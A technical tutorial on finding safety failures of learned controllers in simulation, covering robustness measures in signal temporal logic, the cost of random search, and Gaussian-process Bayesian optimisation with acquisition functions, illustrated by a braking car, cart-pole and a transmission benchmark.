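# Finding safety failures of learned controllers in simulation with Bayesian optimisation

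## What falsification by simulation is and when to use it

Falsification by simulation is a way of testing control software, such as the program that brakes a car or keeps a drone level. The tester runs the software in a simulator under one set of conditions after another, looking for a case in which it breaks a stated safety requirement. One such case shows that the software is unsafe. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's wide use in industry to its ability to scale to large systems, but adds that it cannot give a formal guarantee. Because one run in a good simulator can take minutes, much of the research concerns how to choose the runs. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs already made and uses it to choose the next one.

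### Controllers, simulators and environment parameters

A controller is a program that reads measurements of a physical system and sends commands back to it. It works in closed loop when its commands affect what it measures next. For example, a braking controller slows the car, reads the lower speed from a sensor, and uses it to set the next brake pressure. Small errors can build up in such a loop. A slightly wrong steering command puts the car slightly out of position, and the next command starts from there. A tester therefore has to judge whole runs, because a single command isn't enough to tell whether the car will leave the road.

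Engineers write conventional controllers by hand, whereas a learned controller gets its behaviour from data or practice. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a function from measurements to commands, usually in the form of a neural network. Nobody can tell from the network's weights what it will do in a given situation, such as on an icy road. The policy also keeps changing during training, so test results from an earlier version are not reliable evidence of how the final version will behave. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 4,547 situations from the training log of a parking agent and reran them with the finished agent: 71 recorded failures now passed, and 20 recorded passes now failed.

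A simulator is a program that computes how the controlled system moves in response to the controller's commands. The environment parameters, written e, are the numbers that define one simulated situation, each with a stated range. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, varied seven parameters in a task where a moving cart must balance a pole: four for how the cart and pole start out, two for the pole's mass and length, and one for the strength of the push. Xu and colleagues described a car park with 24 numbers and the starting posture of a simulated humanoid with 47. Inputs that vary over time can also be expressed as parameters. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe 50 seconds of a car's throttle with seven numbers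 and interpolate between them.

Each choice of e gives one run. A counterexample is a choice of e whose run violates the requirement, and falsification is the search for a counterexample.

### A car that brakes for an obstacle

Suppose a car is 50 m from an obstacle. The two environment parameters are the car's speed, from 15 to 25 m/s (54 to 90 km/h), and the friction between its tyres and the road, from 0.3 on a slippery road to 0.9 on a dry one. The controller takes half a second to react and then brakes as hard as the road allows. The requirement is that the car stops before the obstacle, and the margin is 50 m minus the stopping distance. Researchers call such a margin robustness.

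Suppose the friction is 0.6. At 20 m/s the car rolls 10 m during the delay and needs another 34 m to brake, so it stops with 6.0 m to spare. At 25 m/s it rolls 12.5 m and brakes over 53.1 m, a total of 65.6 m. The margin is then −15.6 m, so the setting "25 m/s, friction 0.6" is a counterexample.

Failures fill about 38% of the possible combinations here, so a handful of random tries would find one. The example is useful because a reader can check every number by hand. Real test problems are more complicated. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested emergency braking with a full driving system and a pedestrian who crosses the road. The tests varied the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off and the pedestrian's walking speed. This is only one more parameter than in the invented example, but the accurate simulator also has to reproduce the car's laser sensor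 and the physics of its body, and no formula gives the margin in advance.

### Finding a failure, proving there is none, estimating how often

People who must approve a controller can ask for an example of a failure, a proof that there is none, or a failure rate. These are separate tasks, but the literature does not always use separate terms for them. For example, *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) mainly presents a search for counterexamples, despite its title, and its claim to prove safety depends on assumptions about the statistical model.

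Falsification produces a specific failure that engineers can replay and trace to its cause. The approver then has a solid reason to withhold approval until they repair the controller. A search that finds no failure is much less informative. Confidence grows with further sampling, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, but that leaves open how much confidence a given number of runs justifies. One counterexample also doesn't show how many others there are. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the main drawback is that searches tend to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

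Verification proves that no setting within the ranges leads to a failure. For the braking car, a line of algebra shows that below about 15.7 m/s the car stops in time at any friction of 0.3 or more, so testing those cases would add nothing. An approver would always prefer such a proof, but it is hard to get for a neural network in closed loop.

The usual way to prove that a controller meets its requirement is reachability analysis. The tool starts from the set of all permitted starting states, computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in one time step later, and repeats this to the end of the run. Exact regions are too hard to compute, so tools use simpler, larger shapes, and the excess tends to accumulate from step to step. If the regions avoid all unsafe states, and reach the goal where the requirement names one, the proof is complete. If they touch an unsafe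 state, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come from the excess alone. Tighter shapes reduce the excess, but the computation they need grows steeply with the number of state variables.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran six verification tools on twelve benchmark problems with neural controllers. The requirement holds in eight of the twelve, and the best tool, their own, proved six of those. None of the six tools could certify a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with only four. On a simple wheeled vehicle, also with four state variables, two tools were inconclusive and the other four took between 13 seconds and four and a half hours. These are small systems with known equations. A driving system that receives a rendered street through a simulated sensor has no short list of equations to start from. Arjomandbigdeli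 and colleagues also point out that the verification problem is undecidable for many practical systems, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. Testers therefore treat systems like these as black boxes, setting the inputs and observing the outputs without assuming anything about what lies between.

The failure probability is an estimate of how often the controller will fail in use. Corso and colleagues consider it important for acceptance and certification, since an approver can compare it with a threshold. Estimating it requires a probability for each setting, which falsification does not need. The invented car fails in 38% of cases if every combination of speed and friction is equally likely, but it never fails on roads where friction stays at 0.85 or above. Because the failure rate depends on these probabilities as well as on the controller, an approver should ask where they came from.

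*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation also covers falsification, because the method finds failures while building the estimate. This is true, but an estimate usually needs many more runs than finding a first failure does. Early in development, when the controller will soon change, a first failure is often all the engineers want.

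### Why the cost of a run decides the method

The simplest way to look for a failure is to draw settings at random. This requires no model or tuning, and whether it is good enough depends almost entirely on how long a run takes. Ten thousand runs take 2 hours and 47 minutes at one second each, but 69 days at ten minutes each. Sorokin and colleagues report tens of seconds to several minutes per run for their accurate driving simulators, so ten minutes is slow but not unreasonable.

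How many runs does a tester need? Suppose that failures fill 0.1% of the parameter space. A random run misses them with probability 0.999, and n independent runs all miss them with probability 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that number has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 runs. A handy rule for rare failures is three divided by the share of the space that fails.

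| Share of settings that fail | Random runs for a 95% chance of a hit | At 1 second per run | At 10 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 seconds | 4.8 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 5 minutes | 2.1 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 21 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 8.3 hours | 208 days |

Estimating a failure rate takes even more runs. Plain random sampling needs about 100,000 runs to estimate a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value, although more efficient sampling methods can reduce the number of runs.

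The tester has to run the simulations again after every repair or retraining. Running them in parallel on several computers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time. This is why, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note, researchers measure a method's efficiency mainly by the number of simulations it needs to find a counterexample.

The table also shows when a guided search is not worth the trouble. The finished parking agent of Xu and colleagues failed in 1.4% of the rerun situations. If random draws failed at the same rate, 213 of them would give a 95% chance of at least one failure. At 30 seconds a run, that would take under two hours. A tester who wanted just one failure could therefore have drawn situations at random, but a guided search still made sense because the aim was to collect many different failures under a fixed budget.

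Guided falsification is useful when runs are slow, failures are rare and the system is too complicated for a proof. It also depends on the margin shrinking as test conditions get closer to those that cause failure. In the braking example the margin shrinks steadily as speed rises, so the search can use even safe runs to find failures. If the runs around a failure all have comfortable margins, they don't help locate it, and a guided search may do no better than random sampling.

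### The job in order

1. Write the safety requirement as a number that turns negative when a run violates it.
2. Choose the environment parameters and give each a range that covers the conditions the controller will meet.
3. Search those ranges, using the results so far to decide which setting to simulate next.
4. Where both a cheap and an accurate simulator are at hand, decide which of them should carry out each run.
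5. Rerun every reported failure in the accurate simulator, and if there are none, work out how much the empty search is worth.

The second step can determine whether the search finds a failure. If the tester of the braking car had capped the speed at 15 m/s, there would have been no failure for any search method to find.

### Where the method comes from

Tools from the 2010s made this kind of search routine. Breach and S-TaLiRo, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues still name as mature toolchains, simulate the system, compute the margin and use a search procedure to try to push it below zero. The procedures of that period included simulated annealing, which moves through the space at random and accepts fewer steps that worsen the result as it goes. Ghosh and colleagues objected that such heuristics make no use of earlier simulation results. Bayesian optimisation, which does use them, entered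 the field with work by Deshmukh and colleagues in 2017, on systems with many inputs, and by Ghosh and colleagues in 2018, on requirements with several conditions. In 2022 Shahrooei and colleagues added a second simulator that needs less computation, which they describe as a first for falsification. Two years later Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, used three simulators and tested learned controllers for highway driving, merging and roundabouts. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) applied the single-simulator method to an automated driving function. In the newest work, Sorokin and colleagues train a classifier to predict when a simulator that needs little computation will give the same result as an accurate one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues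 use a large language model to propose the next input, and report that it needed fewer simulations than the established tools, including Bayesian optimisation, on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements.

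## Writing the safety requirement as a number to minimise

Engineers usually write a safety requirement as a sentence, such as "the car stops before the obstacle". A program can check this after each run, but a pass or fail result gives a search too little information. A car that stops 30 m short of the obstacle passes, and so does one that stops 30 cm short, although only the near miss is a clue to where a crash might be found. The tester therefore needs a number that falls as a run gets closer to failure and drops below zero when the run fails.

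### The search as a minimisation

The allowed set, written E, contains every combination of environment parameters within the stated ranges. For a setting e from this set, the simulator produces a trajectory ξ(e), the record of positions, speeds and other quantities over the whole run. A formula then reduces the trajectory to one number, the robustness ρ(e). The requirement has to hold everywhere:

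ρ(e) > 0 for every e in E

Nobody can run every e, but if the lowest value of ρ is positive, all the others are too. Ghosh and colleagues therefore restate the test as a minimisation:

e* = argmin ρ(e), with e in E

Here argmin means the setting at which ρ is lowest. For the braking car, with speed v and friction f, the function is simple enough to write down:

ρ(v, f) = 50 − 0.5v − v² / (2 × 9.81f)

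Its minimum is −68.7 m, at 25 m/s and friction 0.3. Any negative value is a counterexample, so the tester doesn't have to find the minimum. For example, a tester who tries 25 m/s and friction 0.6 gets −15.6 m and can stop.

One reason to keep minimising is that lower values can indicate worse failures, and both Ghosh and colleagues and Shahrooei and colleagues rank failures this way. But whether the ranking reflects severity depends on the formula. At 18 m/s and friction 0.3, the braking car has a robustness of −14.0 m and hits the obstacle at 9.1 m/s. At 25 m/s and friction 0.65, the robustness is −11.5 m, a milder failure by this measure, but the car hits the obstacle at 12.1 m/s. For a tester who cares about injuries, impact speed is a better basis for the number.

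### The rules of signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals over time. Requirements are built from predicates, which are simple conditions such as "speed is below 120". Each predicate has a function that is positive when the condition holds, in this case 120 minus the speed. A few rules combine the values of these functions into the robustness of a longer requirement. Several versions of the rules exist, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the version below, which uses minimum and maximum, as the most common in testing and monitoring.

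| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A single predicate | The value of its function |
| not A | The robustness of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| if A then B | The larger of "not A" and B |
| always A, within a time window | The lowest value of A in the window |
| eventually A, within a time window | The highest value of A in the window |

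The margin of an "and" requirement is the smallest of its parts' margins, because the requirement fails if any part fails. An "or" requirement fails only when both parts fail, so its margin is the larger of the two. "Always" works like an "and" over all the moments in the window, and "eventually" works like an "or" over them. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) note in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* that most industrial requirements have the form "if A then B", where A is a trigger and B is a countermeasure that must follow.

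The rules can also be nested. Ghosh and colleagues tested a controller for driving an underpowered car up a hill. They counted a run as safe if the car reached the goal quickly, or if it stayed near its start and kept its velocity within a bound. The robustness is max(μ₁, min(μ₂, μ₃)), where μ₁ scores the time to the goal, μ₂ the distance from the start and μ₃ the velocity.

The braking requirement is an "always" requirement because the car must be short of the obstacle at every moment. The margin at each moment is 50 minus the car's position. This margin is smallest once the car has stopped, so the rule gives 50 minus the stopping distance, as before.

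Authors disagree about how to classify a robustness of exactly zero. Ghosh and colleagues count it as a violation, Shahrooei and colleagues count it as safe, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* treats it as inconclusive. The difference rarely matters for a continuous margin, but a tester who compares results from two tools should check which convention each one uses.

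### Two requirements worked through

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that must fly below 3 m whenever its battery is below 30%. With the battery level b as a fraction and the height h in metres, the "if A then B" rule gives

ρ = max(b − 0.3, 3 − h)

At 80% battery and 10 m, the two values are 0.5 and −7, so the robustness is 0.5 and the quadcopter is safe. At 25% and 2 m, they are −0.05 and 1, so the robustness is 1 and the quadcopter is also safe. At 25% and 5 m, they are −0.05 and −2, so the robustness is −0.05, a violation. The violation looks tiny even though the quadcopter is 2 m too high, because five more percentage points of battery would also have satisfied the requirement. For a whole flight, "always" takes the lowest robustness over time.

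The other example comes from a standard benchmark, a model of a car with an automatic transmission. The car starts from rest, and the tester controls the throttle and brake for 50 seconds. The speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, so the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show two inputs that don't use the brake. In the first, the tester starts at full throttle and later releases it. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the window and the robustness is +0.42, whereas a pass/fail check would not show how close this input came to failing. In the second, the tester holds full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, and the robustness is −0.21.

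In the near miss, the car goes over 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end, so the requirement still holds. No search method will report this as a failure, so a tester who finds it unsatisfactory has to change the requirement.

### Turning an input signal into a few numbers

The seven numbers that describe the throttle in this benchmark are control points, the signal's values at evenly spaced times. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let each range from 0 to 100 and describe the brake with three more control points, each ranging from 0 to 325. One input is therefore a point in a ten-dimensional space.

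The spacing between points limits which failures the search can find. Three brake points over 50 seconds are 25 seconds apart, so no setting can represent a driver who presses the brake for only two seconds. More points allow more varied signals but give the search more dimensions to cover.

Some of the dimensions may also be unnecessary. The throttle points are 8.3 seconds apart. With straight-line interpolation, the throttle during the first 20 seconds depends only on its first four points, and the brake only on its first two. The other four numbers don't affect this requirement, so a tester who works this out beforehand can search six dimensions instead of ten.

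### A complete specification for a learned controller

The pole-balancing task, usually called cart-pole, shows all the parts together. In their 2024 version, Shahrooei and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning in the most accurate of their simulators and then varied six quantities:

| Environment parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Change in cart position | −2 to 2 |
| Change in cart velocity | −0.05 to 0.05 |
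| Change in pole angle | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Change in the pole's angular velocity | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Pole mass | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Pole length | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The 2022 test by Shahrooei and colleagues also varied the strength of the push, from 0 to 10. The later version fixes it at a different value in each simulator.

A run is safe if the cart's position x stays between −1 and 1, its momentum p stays below 1 in absolute value, and the pole's angle θ stays within 9 degrees of vertical. All three conditions have to hold throughout, so the robustness is

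ρ(e) = lowest value over the run of min(1 − |x|, 1 − |p|, 9° − |θ|)

The formula does not refer to the neural network, so the tester can use the same specification with another controller and repeat the test after each retraining.

### When one condition always decides the minimum

The cart-pole formula compares a position, a momentum and an angle, so its result depends on the units. Suppose the cart is at 0.5 with a momentum of 0.3 and the pole leans by 3 degrees. In radians, the angle margin is 0.105, which is smaller than the position margin of 0.5, so the angle determines the robustness. In degrees, the angle margin is 6, so the position determines it instead. The angle margin in radians can never exceed 0.157, so a cart drifting towards its position limit cannot affect the robustness until it is within 0.157 of that limit.

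Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. One of their examples requires a car's speed to exceed 20 whenever its engine is above 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin runs into the thousands and the speed margin into the tens, so one can completely hide the other. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the mismatch worse.

A tester can detect the problem by recording which condition decided the robustness in each run. If it is nearly always the same one, the others have almost no effect on the search. The simplest remedy is to divide each margin by its limit. In the cart-pole example, this gives easily compared margins of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.67. The scaling changes how the search finds failures but not which settings count as failures, because dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign.

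Rescaling signals so that their margins are of similar size can make the search worse. Zhang and colleagues tested the transmission model against the requirement that vehicle speed stays below a limit and engine speed below 4,780 rpm. They multiplied vehicle speed and its limit by the same factor, which doesn't affect which inputs fail, and ran an evolutionary search in the Breach tool 30 times for each of five speed limits. With the original units, an average of 11.2 of the 30 searches found a failure. Multiplying vehicle speed by 10, which made the two margins similar in size, lowered the average to 0.4, while dividing it by 100 instead raised the average to 29.6.

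This happened because speed could break its limit but engine speed could not. With similar scales, the search kept lowering an engine-speed margin that would never reach zero. With speed scaled down, the speed margin was always the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues did not test Bayesian optimisation, but it would minimise the same misleading number. Equal scaling is a reasonable default, but a tester whose search finds nothing should also try each condition on its own. This is valid for an "and" requirement, because breaking one condition breaks the whole requirement.

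Zhang and colleagues automated that idea. Their program treats the conditions like slot machines with unknown payouts. It repeatedly picks one to try to break, favouring the one whose margin has fallen by the largest fraction so far. Because it compares fractions, the conditions' different units don't affect the choice. In the case where plain search averaged 0.4 successes, their two versions averaged 28.4 and 27.6. However, the method handles only two conditions joined by "and" or "or", and in the "or" case it relies on each condition being fairly easy to break separately.

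### Flat stretches and jumps

A search guided by ρ needs ρ to change when e changes. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a small change in the signals changes robustness at most proportionally, provided that the function for each condition also has this property. Gear number does not change this way, because it only takes whole values. If the requirement is that the car stays below fourth gear for ten seconds, the margin is 4 minus the highest gear reached. A car driving slowly in third and a car about to shift into fourth both score 1.

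The problem is more awkward when gear is only part of a requirement. Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, use the rule that speed stays below 50 km/h in third gear or lower and below 200 km/h otherwise. They point out that two logically equivalent ways of writing such a rule can give different robustness. One is "either the gear is low and speed is below 50, or the gear is high and speed is below 200". The other is "if the gear is low then speed is below 50, and if it is high then speed is below 200". Taking 3.5 minus the gear number as the margin for "low gear" gives these values at a single moment:

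| Gear and speed | Either/or wording | If/then wording | Both wordings, gear margin × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 30 km/h | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Third, 45 km/h | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Third, 60 km/h | −0.5 | −0.5 | −10 |
| Fourth, 100 km/h | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |

In the either/or wording, the gear margin masks the effect of speed on the robustness. The if/then wording does better in third gear, but its robustness is just as flat in fourth. Multiplying the gear margin by 1,000 solves this in both wordings, because speed then determines the robustness everywhere. But it also makes the robustness jump between gears. At 49 km/h the robustness is 1 in third gear and 151 in fourth, so nothing guides the search to shift down into third, where the failure is.

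Flat stretches show up as many runs with exactly the same robustness. Simulators can cause them too. If the braking simulator freezes the car at the moment of impact, the position never gets past 50 m and every crash scores zero, whether the car hit at 2 m/s or 20 m/s. Letting the simulated car roll on, or scoring impact speed, makes the scores differ again. Another common cause is a requirement checker that only outputs 1 or 0. Eddeland and colleagues wrote a translator that turns such checkers into STL. A direct translation can produce unwieldy formulas. The one for a single limit over ten seconds, in steps of a hundredth of a second, had more than 31,000 characters.

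Even without discrete signals, ρ can change abruptly. A learned controller may respond to a slightly different starting position with a different action, after which the two runs diverge. The minimum and maximum also put kinks in ρ wherever a different condition starts to determine its value. Ghosh and colleagues avoid fitting a smooth model across those kinks by modelling each condition separately.

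### Other ways to measure robustness

The minimum depends only on the worst moment of the worst condition, so a car that touches 119 for an instant gets the same score as one that holds 119 for ten seconds. Eddeland and colleagues compared this standard version with an additive one, in which all the conditions contribute to the value, on several benchmark models. The better choice depended on both the model and the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues mention versions that replace the hard minimum and maximum with averages or smooth functions, but did not test them. According to Zhang and colleagues, replacing the minimum and maximum with other fixed operations, such as addition and multiplication, does not remove the scale problem.

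Smoothing can also get the sign wrong. A common smooth replacement for the minimum of two margins a and b is

−(1/k) ln(e^(−ka) + e^(−kb))

With k = 5 and both margins at 0.1, the smooth value is −0.04, so a run that meets both conditions looks like a failure. A larger k reduces the error but brings back the kink. The tester can avoid this by using the smooth value to guide the search and the ordinary robustness to decide whether a run has failed.

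None of this evidence is a strong reason to start with an alternative to the standard version. The standard version is easy to compute and explain, and its sign is reliable. An alternative is worth trying when the search stalls.

### Failures that say little about the controller

Ranges that are too wide produce failures that could never happen in the real system, or that no controller could prevent. Ghosh and colleagues set their ranges around the values the controller was trained on. They reason that a simulator's parameters are estimates of the true values, so nearby values could well occur in the real system.

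The braking example is less carefully designed, because it includes collisions that the controller's delay does not cause. At 25 m/s and friction 0.6, the counterexample used so far, braking alone takes 53.1 m, so a controller with no delay would still hit the obstacle. The same is true of more than half of the failing combinations in the stated ranges. These failures are a reason to drive more slowly on slippery roads, and speeding up the controller's reaction would not prevent them. At 23 m/s and friction 0.6, the delay does cause the collision. The car overshoots by 6.4 m, but without the delay it would have stopped with 5.1 m to spare.

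Published set-ups can have similar problems. The 2022 cart-pole test allowed a push of zero, which leaves the controller unable to influence the cart. Its position range of −2 to 2 is also wider than the required −1 to 1. If those numbers are starting positions, half of the range violates the requirement before the controller acts. They may not be starting positions, because a start at 2 would give a position margin of −1, whereas the worst robustness that Shahrooei and colleagues reported in 2022 averaged about −0.10. It is unclear from the description how the change in position is applied in the run.

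Failures clustered at the edge of a range may be ones that no controller could have avoided, although real failures often lie there too. A more reliable check is to compute the robustness at the first time step and discard settings where it is already negative. Where possible, the tester should also run the best possible controller on each reported failure. This is easy for a braking car but much harder for a car in traffic, where nobody knows what the best controller would do. Narrowing the ranges takes less work but risks excluding real failures.

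### When one setting gives many results

So far each setting e has had a single robustness value. Many simulators contain random elements, such as sensor noise, so the same e can pass in one run and fail in the next. If the braking controller's delay varied randomly between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds, the average robustness at 21 m/s and friction 0.6 would be +2.0 m, which looks safe. But the car would hit the obstacle whenever the delay exceeded 0.6 seconds, in about a quarter of runs.

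Running the same setting several times reveals the problem, and also remedies it if the tester keeps the lowest value instead of the average. In this example, five runs would have a 77% chance of catching a failure, but would take five times as much computation. Fixing the simulator's random seed needs no extra runs and makes every run repeatable, but the result then holds for only one sequence of random numbers.

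Ghosh and colleagues used a more thorough approach in a test with an unreliable distance sensor. A car approached an obstacle 5 m away and received 100 sensor readings, each between 4.5 and 5.5 m. They made every reading an environment parameter, so the search chose the sensor errors and each setting had only one outcome. This turned a small problem into one with 100 dimensions. The search can also pick a sequence of errors that a real sensor would almost never produce, so the tester still has to judge how likely the failure is.

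The statistical model can also account for some randomness. Ghosh and colleagues, like Shahrooei and colleagues, include a noise term that treats each measured robustness as the true value plus a normally distributed error. This suits small, even scatter around a single value, but it poorly describes a setting where the car usually stops comfortably and occasionally doesn't brake at all. The tester needs to run such a setting repeatedly.

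## Searching for failures with a Gaussian-process model

Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to predict the robustness ρ at untried settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction. A scoring rule, called the acquisition function, then uses these predictions and uncertainties to choose the next run. The Gaussian process (GP) is still the most common model, according to the survey *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which lists random forests and several kinds of neural network as alternatives.

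### What a Gaussian process assumes

A GP treats the unknown values of ρ as random variables with a joint normal distribution. Each setting has a mean and a standard deviation, and each pair of settings has a covariance, which determines how much we learn about one from a run at the other. The tester fixes the means, standard deviations and covariances before the first run by choosing a prior mean and a kernel.

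The prior mean is the model's prediction where it has no data. Ghosh and colleagues set it to zero because they know nothing about the system in advance. In falsification, zero is also the border between passing and failing, so the model gives every setting far from all completed runs a 50% chance of failing. This draws the search towards unexplored regions. According to Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), the more common choice is a constant estimated from the data. Unexplored regions then look about as safe as the average run.

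The kernel is a formula for the covariance. A popular one is the squared exponential, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

k(e, e′) = s₀² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two settings, s₀ is the prior standard deviation of ρ, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which ρ changes appreciably. The values of ρ at two settings one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at two length scales and to 0.01 at three, where a run at one setting gives almost no information about ρ at the other. With several environment parameters, each normally gets its own length scale, because a change of 0.5 is small for a speed in metres per second but large for a friction coefficient.

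Finally, the model includes a noise variance σ², which describes the random scatter in each measured value. It can be practically zero for a simulator that always gives the same result for the same setting. Frazier still advises using a tiny value such as 10⁻⁶, because the computation can become unstable when two runs have very similar settings.

After n runs, the model's prediction at a new setting e has this mean and variance:

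mₙ(e) = kₙ(e) (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

sₙ²(e) = k(e, e) − kₙ(e) (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(e)ᵀ

The vector yₙ holds the measured robustness values. The row vector kₙ(e) holds the covariances between e and each completed run, and the matrix Kₙ holds those between the completed runs. The matrix I is the identity, so σ²I adds the noise variance to each run's own variance.

The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. Nearby runs get more weight through kₙ(e), and the inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so two almost identical runs don't count twice. A larger σ² reduces the influence of every measurement. The variance starts at its prior value k(e, e) and drops by the amount the runs explain. It doesn't contain yₙ, so as long as the kernel stays the same, the uncertainty depends only on where the runs were. These formulas are for a prior mean of zero. For any other prior mean, the tester subtracts it from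 the measurements and adds it back to the prediction.

### One step by hand

With friction fixed at 0.6, speed is the only parameter in the braking-car example. Two completed runs gave margins of +23.4 m at 15 m/s and +6.0 m at 20 m/s. The model has a prior mean of zero, a prior standard deviation of 20 m, a length scale of 5 m/s and no noise.

The prior variance is 20² = 400. Speeds 5 m/s apart have a covariance of 400 × 0.607 = 242.6, and speeds 10 m/s apart have 400 × 0.135 = 54.1. For the untried speed of 25 m/s, the formula gives weights of −0.368 for the run at 15 m/s and 0.830 for the run at 20 m/s:

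mean = −0.368 × 23.4 + 0.830 × 6.0 ≈ −3.6

variance = 400 − (−0.368 × 54.1 + 0.830 × 242.6) ≈ 219

The standard deviation is therefore 14.8 m. The slower run has a negative weight because a high margin there, followed by a low one at 20 m/s, indicates a downward trend. The prediction from the 20 m/s run alone would have been +3.7.

At 17.5 m/s, halfway between the two runs, both weights are 0.549. The mean is 16.2 m and the standard deviation is only 3.5 m. The true margin there is 15.2 m.

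One way to choose the next run is to subtract two standard deviations from the predicted mean at each speed and pick the speed with the lowest result. This gives +9.2 at 17.5 m/s and −33.2 at 25 m/s, which is the lowest in the range. The simulator returns −15.6 m at 25 m/s, so the third run is a counterexample. The predicted mean of −3.6 was too high because the zero prior mean pulls predictions towards zero away from the data. The error was less than one standard deviation.

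If the search continues, the new run reduces the uncertainty of nearby predictions. At 22.5 m/s, the prediction changes from −1.3 to −7.2, and its standard deviation falls from 7.8 to 2.7. The true value is −4.3.

### Four ways to score the next run

An acquisition function can reward improving the objective, learning where the optimum is, or learning its value (*Sampling from Gaussian Processes*, 2025). For a tester looking for failures, it could also reward the chance that the next run fails.

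The rule in the worked step is the lower confidence bound:

LCB(e) = mₙ(e) − β sₙ(e)

The search runs the setting with the lowest bound. Increasing β shifts the search from settings already predicted to be bad towards settings where the model's predictions are uncertain. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) describes the best value of β as an open question. It uses β = √(0.125 ln(2j + 1)), where j is the number of simulations. This gives 0.37 at the first simulation and 0.87 at the 200th, so the search explored much less than it would have with β = 2.

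Expected improvement is the average amount by which a run would beat the lowest robustness so far, b, counting zero when it doesn't beat it:

EI(e) = (b − mₙ)Φ(z) + sₙφ(z), with z = (b − mₙ)/sₙ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Močkus proposed expected improvement in 1975, and Jones and colleagues popularised it in 1998. Frazier says it performs well and is easy to use. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) lists it as one of three popular choices, along with the confidence bound and a form of entropy search.

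The probability of falling below zero is the simplest:

P(ρ(e) < 0) = Φ(−mₙ(e)/sₙ(e))

General-purpose optimisation software often offers a related function, the probability of improvement, which measures the chance of beating b. Beating b is a poor target for falsification. If the lowest margin so far is 6.0 m, a run with 5.9 m counts as an improvement but brings the tester no closer to a failure worth reporting. Ramezani and colleagues point out that the target needs to be negative for falsification.

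| Acquisition function | At 17.5 m/s | At 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound, β = 2 | +9.2 m | −33.2 m |
| Expected improvement | 0.002 m | 11.9 m |
| Probability of falling below zero | About 2 in a million | 60% |

All three criteria select 25 m/s here, but they can rank settings differently. Suppose the lowest margin so far is 2 m and there are two candidate settings. Setting A has a predicted mean of −1 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so it is almost certainly a mild failure. Setting B has a mean of 5 m and a standard deviation of 12 m, so it is probably safe but could be a serious failure. The probability of failure favours A, at 98% against 34%. Expected improvement slightly favours B, at 3.4 m against 3.0 m, and the lower confidence bound strongly favours B, at −19 m against −2 m.

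Entropy search chooses the run that should reveal most about the location of the minimum, e*. The model implies a probability distribution Pₙ(e*) for this location, and its entropy H measures how spread out the distribution is. The score is the expected drop in entropy:

α(e) = H(Pₙ(e*)) − E[H(Pₙ(e* | ρ(e)))]

The second term averages over the possible results of the run at e. For example, if four settings are equally likely to be the minimum, the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39. A run that is certain to rule out two of them and leave the other two equally likely reduces the entropy to ln 2 = 0.69, so its score is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. Such a run can be valuable even when the model predicts that it will be safe.

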